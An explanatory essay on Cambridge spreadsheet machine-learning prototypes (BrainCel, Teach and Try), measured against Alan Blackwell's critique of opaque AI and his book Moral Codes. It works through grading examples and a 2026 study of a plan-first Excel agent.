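BrainCel's designers hoped that people would learn about modelling by using it. In 2016, Sarkar, in *Interactive machine learning*, a poster accompanying his paper *Constructivist Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, gave a theory of how this might happen. Constructivism is the view that people build knowledge through the interaction of their ideas with their experiences, and do not simply receive it. Sarkar connected four of its themes to BrainCel:

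- **Task ownership.** People are more motivated to learn when the problem is their own, and spreadsheet users can model their own data.
- **Ill-defined problems.** No fixed rule determines when a model is good enough, so users have to make a judgement and be able to defend it.
- **Perturbation.** An experience that doesn't fit someone's ideas forces them to revise those ideas. A wrong prediction can do this.
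- **Reflexivity.** People understand more when they examine their own thinking, and the line graphs let them look back at how their actions changed the model.

The study's results fit parts of this account. Participants faced an ill-defined problem when deciding how to repair a wrong guess, and surprising results led them to ask better questions. But they worked on flowers and animals that the researchers had chosen, so the study provides no evidence about ownership. Perturbation also requires the user to notice the mistake. A user who sees a green row and accepts a wrong species has no reason to revise anything, so the gap between closeness and agreement is a problem for learning as well as for accuracy.

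Sarkar listed three further themes that his work had not addressed: people construct meaning together, their history and culture shape what they learn, and tools change the culture that produced them. BrainCel's displays were designed for one person at a screen. In an office, the person who trains the model may not be the one who later relies on its guesses, and a colleague who receives only the completed spreadsheet would see none of the colours, lines or neighbours that BrainCel displays.

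## Is this a programmable alternative to opaque AI?

In October 2015, the same year as the BrainCel paper, Blackwell published his own critique of machine learning, *Interacting with an Inferred World*. He warned of inhumane design by people who neglect the individual, social and political consequences of their technical decisions. He did not share the popular fear of maliciously intelligent computers.

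The AI of the 1980s used symbols and rules that programmers wrote, and critics complained that these programs were disconnected from real situations. Machine learning addressed this by inferring models from huge quantities of real data, but Blackwell thought this created a new problem by treating people as sources of data. A computer passes the Turing test if judges can't tell it from a human. Blackwell worried that a computer might pass because the human had become too much like a computer.

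Blackwell's main example was a 2011 experiment by Jack Gallant's research group, which recorded brain activity while people watched films. The group published blurry pictures that many people took for images captured from inside the brain. Blackwell concluded from the published method that each picture was an average of the 100 library clips that best fitted the viewer's brain signal. Averaging only one or two clips would have shown an obviously different film, and averaging 10,000 would have produced a brown smear. With 100, people saw a face in the blur and thought the machine had found it.

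BrainCel similarly estimates a number by averaging the closest matching rows, but it also draws lines to those rows. Printing the 100 clips beside the blur would have been the equivalent in the brain experiment, and few people would then have mistaken the blur for a dream.

Parts of Blackwell's critique hardly apply to the spreadsheet tools. He objected to companies that build models from other people's books, songs and online behaviour without credit or payment, whereas spreadsheet users train on rows from a sheet they already have. The people described in those rows are in a weaker position than the user. Blackwell pointed out that anyone who deals with a learned model submits to a comparison with the people in its data. Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing game controller, could fail to work for users with missing limbs because its training data did not allow for them. In the grading example,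 the teacher can correct the model, but a student who is graded wrongly never sees the model.

### Control at one remove

The most important objection here is that users have less direct control over a learned system. They can change what an ordinary program does by changing an instruction, but Blackwell argued that they can change a learned system's behaviour only "at one remove", by changing the data. They have to second-guess the algorithm and search for the combination of examples that will produce the model they want. He thought this could be harder than learning a scripting language.

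One of his examples was TiVo, a television recorder that inferred its owner's tastes. In 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* advised owners on what to do if their TiVo had wrongly inferred that they were gay. TiVo's developers briefly released a test version of "Teach TiVo", a function for correcting the inferred model, but the company decided to refine its algorithms instead.

The Cambridge prototypes gave users the kind of function that TiVo dropped, but using it still involves second-guessing. Suppose the teacher uses BrainCel with *k* = 3 and has taught it with the same six students as before: 90 and 78 (A), 62 and 54 (B), and 40 and 31 (C).

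| Taught rows | Guess for a 73 (should be B) | Guess for a 75 (should be A) |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | A | A |
| After adding a 74 with a B | B | B |
| After also adding a 75 with an A | A | A |

Each correction fixes one student's grade but makes the other's wrong. After the first correction, the nearest neighbours of the 75 are the 74, the 78 and the 62. Two of these are Bs, so the guess for the 75 becomes B, which is wrong. Its mean distance from its neighbours also falls, from 10.3 to 5.7, which moves the row towards green despite the wrong guess. With a formula, the teacher would type 75 as the boundary and both grades would be right.

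A defender of BrainCel could reply that the teacher has to guess much less because the consequences are visible. The teacher can follow the lines from the 75 and see which rows outweighed the 78. Participants in the study worked in roughly this way. But guesses did not update automatically, so the teacher would find the second error only by asking for that guess again.

Users can also see the cause of an error without being able to fix it. Setting *k* to 1 would make both guesses right with the same eight taught rows, but BrainCel didn't let users change *k* or the distance measure. They could only look for more students near the boundary, and the class might not have any.

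### What Blackwell wanted systems to show

Blackwell closed the 2015 paper with proposals for making learned models easier to understand and criticise. Some concern features, the pieces of information a model uses to make its judgement. He reproduced two artificial images that a neural network had classified as school buses, although neither looked like one. People could not interpret the first. The second had the yellow and black colouring of American school buses, so a viewer could guess what the network had learned and predict that it might fail in other countries. BrainCel's features are easier to understand because they are columns with familiar names. However, the length of each line in its network combines all the columns, so users can't see which of them made two rows similar.

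Blackwell also wanted users to know where a model's labels came from. The labels in a training set, which researchers call "ground truth", are often judgements that particular people made for particular purposes. He noted that software for tagging parts of speech commonly learns from *Wall Street Journal* text, so it does worse with people whose language differs from the newspaper's. Spreadsheet users know whose judgement the labels reflect because they vouched for the rows themselves, but a colleague who inherits the sheet does not know this.

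Blackwell wanted users to see how confident a system was in its choice, so they could tell one that won by 51% to 49% from one that won with 99%. He pointed to Dasher, a text-entry system he had worked on with David MacKay, which makes more likely letters larger on the screen. BrainCel's colours can't show this difference because they aren't based on the neighbours' votes.

He also warned about errors. Researchers consider 90% accuracy good, but in an interactive system it means users must correct one action in ten, and each correction takes conscious attention. An error rate of 1% could be even more dangerous, because people may stop checking. The BrainCel sessions were too short to test this.

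Blackwell drew his final suggestions from work in his own research group. One concerns programming by example, in which software infers what to do in future from what the user does now. He complained that such systems often fail to ask for confirmation or to cope when users change their minds, and he wanted them to represent explicitly what they had inferred. Teach and Try and BrainCel would have been natural examples, but he cited none of Sarkar's papers and mentioned him only in the acknowledgements, where he thanked him for feedback.

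### Three tests from *Moral Codes*

The book followed in August 2024. According to Penguin Random House's *Moral Codes* page, its thesis is that people need better programming languages more than they need more AI. The title is partly an acronym, expanded in the New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"* as More Open Representations, Access to Learning, and Control Over Digital Expression. Willard McCarty, announcing the book to an online discussion group before publication, explained its aim: people must be able to instruct computers, understand what they are doing and "make changes on our own terms".

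BrainCel does well on open representations because it displays its model. Teach and Try is less open, since it hides the model that connects the taught rows to the predictions.

The evidence on learning is promising but limited, because neither user study tested what people knew before and after. Blackwell's criterion may also require more than a good interface. Christopher Newfield, whom Stephen Downes quotes on the book, thinks it requires "widespread social means to learn everyday programming", but both prototypes taught one person at a time.

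Both prototypes fall short on control. *Moral Codes*, according to its blurb, draws on end-user programming research and gives priority to "direct specification of computer behavior". In the prototypes, users specify behavior indirectly by choosing examples, however clear the display is.

A small change to Teach and Try would have brought it much closer. Its decision tree for the six students could go into the sheet as a formula:

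=IF(A2>62,"A",IF(A2>40,"B","C"))

A teacher who saw this could replace 62 with 74 and 40 with 49, and every whole-number score would get the right grade. But Teach and Try wrote only the resulting letter into the cell. Sarkar (2023) recounts in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* that Microsoft's Flash Fill at first hid the programs it generated but later showed users the formulas in some cases. The switch to k-NN in BrainCel was a disadvantage here, because a small decision tree reduces to a short rule that someone could edit and a k-NN model doesn't.

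The prototypes are therefore best described as partial programmable alternatives. They are fairly open and may be educational, but they offer little control. Calling them forerunners of *Moral Codes* is an interpretation based on comparing the designs with the book's criteria, not on any statement by Blackwell.

### Editing the model itself

Users of Gatherminer, the time-series tool from Sarkar's thesis, can't edit its decision tree either, but they have less need to because the tree doesn't fill in any cells. It only offers an explanation of the patch the user selected, and a manager can read that explanation, check it against other knowledge and reject it. The risk arises earlier, when the software arranges the rows to make patches stand out, because some patches will appear by chance.

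Another project from the group went further towards direct control. In 2016, Maria Gorinova, Sarkar, Blackwell and Don Syme published *A Live, Multiple-Representation Probabilistic Programming Environment for Novices*, which Sarkar lists as a summary of Gorinova's undergraduate dissertation. In probabilistic programming, the user writes a model as code, including the quantities they are unsure of, and the computer infers those quantities from the data. A "live" environment gives continuous feedback as the user edits, and a "multiple-representation" environment shows the same program in more than one form.

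The grading problem shows what this kind of programming adds. Let *b* be the lowest score that earns an A. The teacher might write one line saying that *b* could be any whole number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and another saying that scores of at least *b* earn an A. A 62 with a B and a 78 with an A then leave 16 possible values for *b*, from 63 to 78. A student who scored 73 gets an A if *b* is 73 or less, so

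P(A | 73) = 11/16 ≈ 0.69

The program rates the wrong grade as more likely, but it also reports how uncertain that result is. If the teacher remembers that the boundaries were multiples of 25, they can change the first line to allow only those values. Only 75 is then possible, and the probability of an A drops to zero. The teacher has corrected the model without finding another student. Teach and Try and BrainCel had no way for users to enter that kind of knowledge.

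This meets the demand for control better than either spreadsheet prototype, but users must learn a language and think in probabilities. In his thesis, Sarkar set out to let people start without first learning any abstractions. Selecting cells suits people who have examples but no rule, while code suits people who know part of the rule. The teacher has examples and knows part of the rule, so a tool that accepted both kinds of input would suit them best.

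### When an agent edits the spreadsheet

Since then, generative AI has given people a third way to instruct a spreadsheet, by asking for the result in plain language. In his 2023 essay, Sarkar asked whether people who are not professional programmers would still need code. He gave eight reasons why they might, including control, debugging and trust, and considered how each could weaken as models improved. For example, a more detailed prompt can restore some control without code.

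He expected trust to be among the more durable reasons. People who see a total calculated with SUM can rely on a tested procedure, whereas a model's explanation of its own work may be false. In one of his examples, a user asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model wrote code that selected the rows where "Host City" was New Orleans, so it counted the games played in the city. Models have improved greatly since then, but anyone who can read the column name in the code can still catch this kind of mistake.

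Sarkar also asked what would happen to Blackwell's account of attention investment if automation took almost no effort to set up. In the teacher's invented figures, grading by hand takes ten minutes, setting up a model takes two, and repairing a bad one takes twenty. Automation saves time on average when 2 + 20*p* < 10, so *p*, the chance of a bad model, must be below 40%. An agent that cut the setup time to zero would raise this limit only to 50%. If a readable formula cut the repair time to five minutes, automation would save time even if the first attempt were certain to be wrong, provided that the teacher noticed the error. On these figures, making the result easier to read and repair helps more than producing it faster.

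The essay ends by quoting an early online edition of *Moral Codes*, in which Blackwell wrote that with suitable notations people "can use simple automation to make their lives less mechanical". Sarkar contrasted this with "unprogrammable AI tools" that take freedom away from users. Sarkar himself connected end-user programming research with Blackwell's book, though he did not single out the spreadsheet prototypes. He wrote about the issue again in *Autonotism* (2026), subtitled "the choices we could have made in AI-assisted programming".

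A Microsoft team that included Sarkar tested this more directly. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a Plan Mode for an AI agent that works in Excel. The agent first reads the workbook and asks clarifying questions. It then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit, reorder or run in part. It can't change the workbook until the user presses a button to run the plan. In February 2026, 24 people who knew how to use formulas did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with Act Mode, in which the agent starts work at once. Half the tasks involved creating a budget or schedule, and half choosing a holiday or film from a dataset.

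| | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Mean turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements that users stated after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Users very satisfied with the spreadsheet (of 24) | 22 | 23 |

In Plan Mode, people stated more of what they wanted before the agent changed the sheet, by answering 88 of its 99 questions. The finished workbooks had similar contents in Plan Mode and Act Mode, but participants preferred Plan Mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration. The preference was clearer for creating a spreadsheet than for analysing data, and people who liked to refine their work as they went were more neutral. The tutorial may have contributed to this preference, since it demonstrated Plan Mode's special controls and Act Mode had none.

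Only two participants edited the plan directly, although fourteen praised the ability to do so. Kumar and colleagues concluded that such controls have value even when people don't use them. This finding can be read less favourably in light of Sarkar's 2023 essay, where he distinguished control from the feeling of agency and mentioned buttons at pedestrian crossings that calm people without affecting the lights. Plan Mode does give users control, because the agent follows an edited plan, and ten participants changed the first plan, mostly by chat. But the tasks had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether people would catch a wrong plan. Kumar and colleagues also raised the possibility that users were deferring to the agent on what mattered.

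By Blackwell's criteria, the plan is an open representation that users can change directly, which neither Cambridge prototype offered. But the team told the agent to leave out low-level details, so a step such as "assign a grade to each student" would read the same whether the agent put the boundary at 75 or at 70. The teacher would have to look in the cells to find out. If the agent had written a formula there, the teacher could read the boundary and correct it, even though the model that wrote the formula remained opaque. If it had filled the column with letters instead, the teacher would have to check the grades one at a time, as with Teach and Try.
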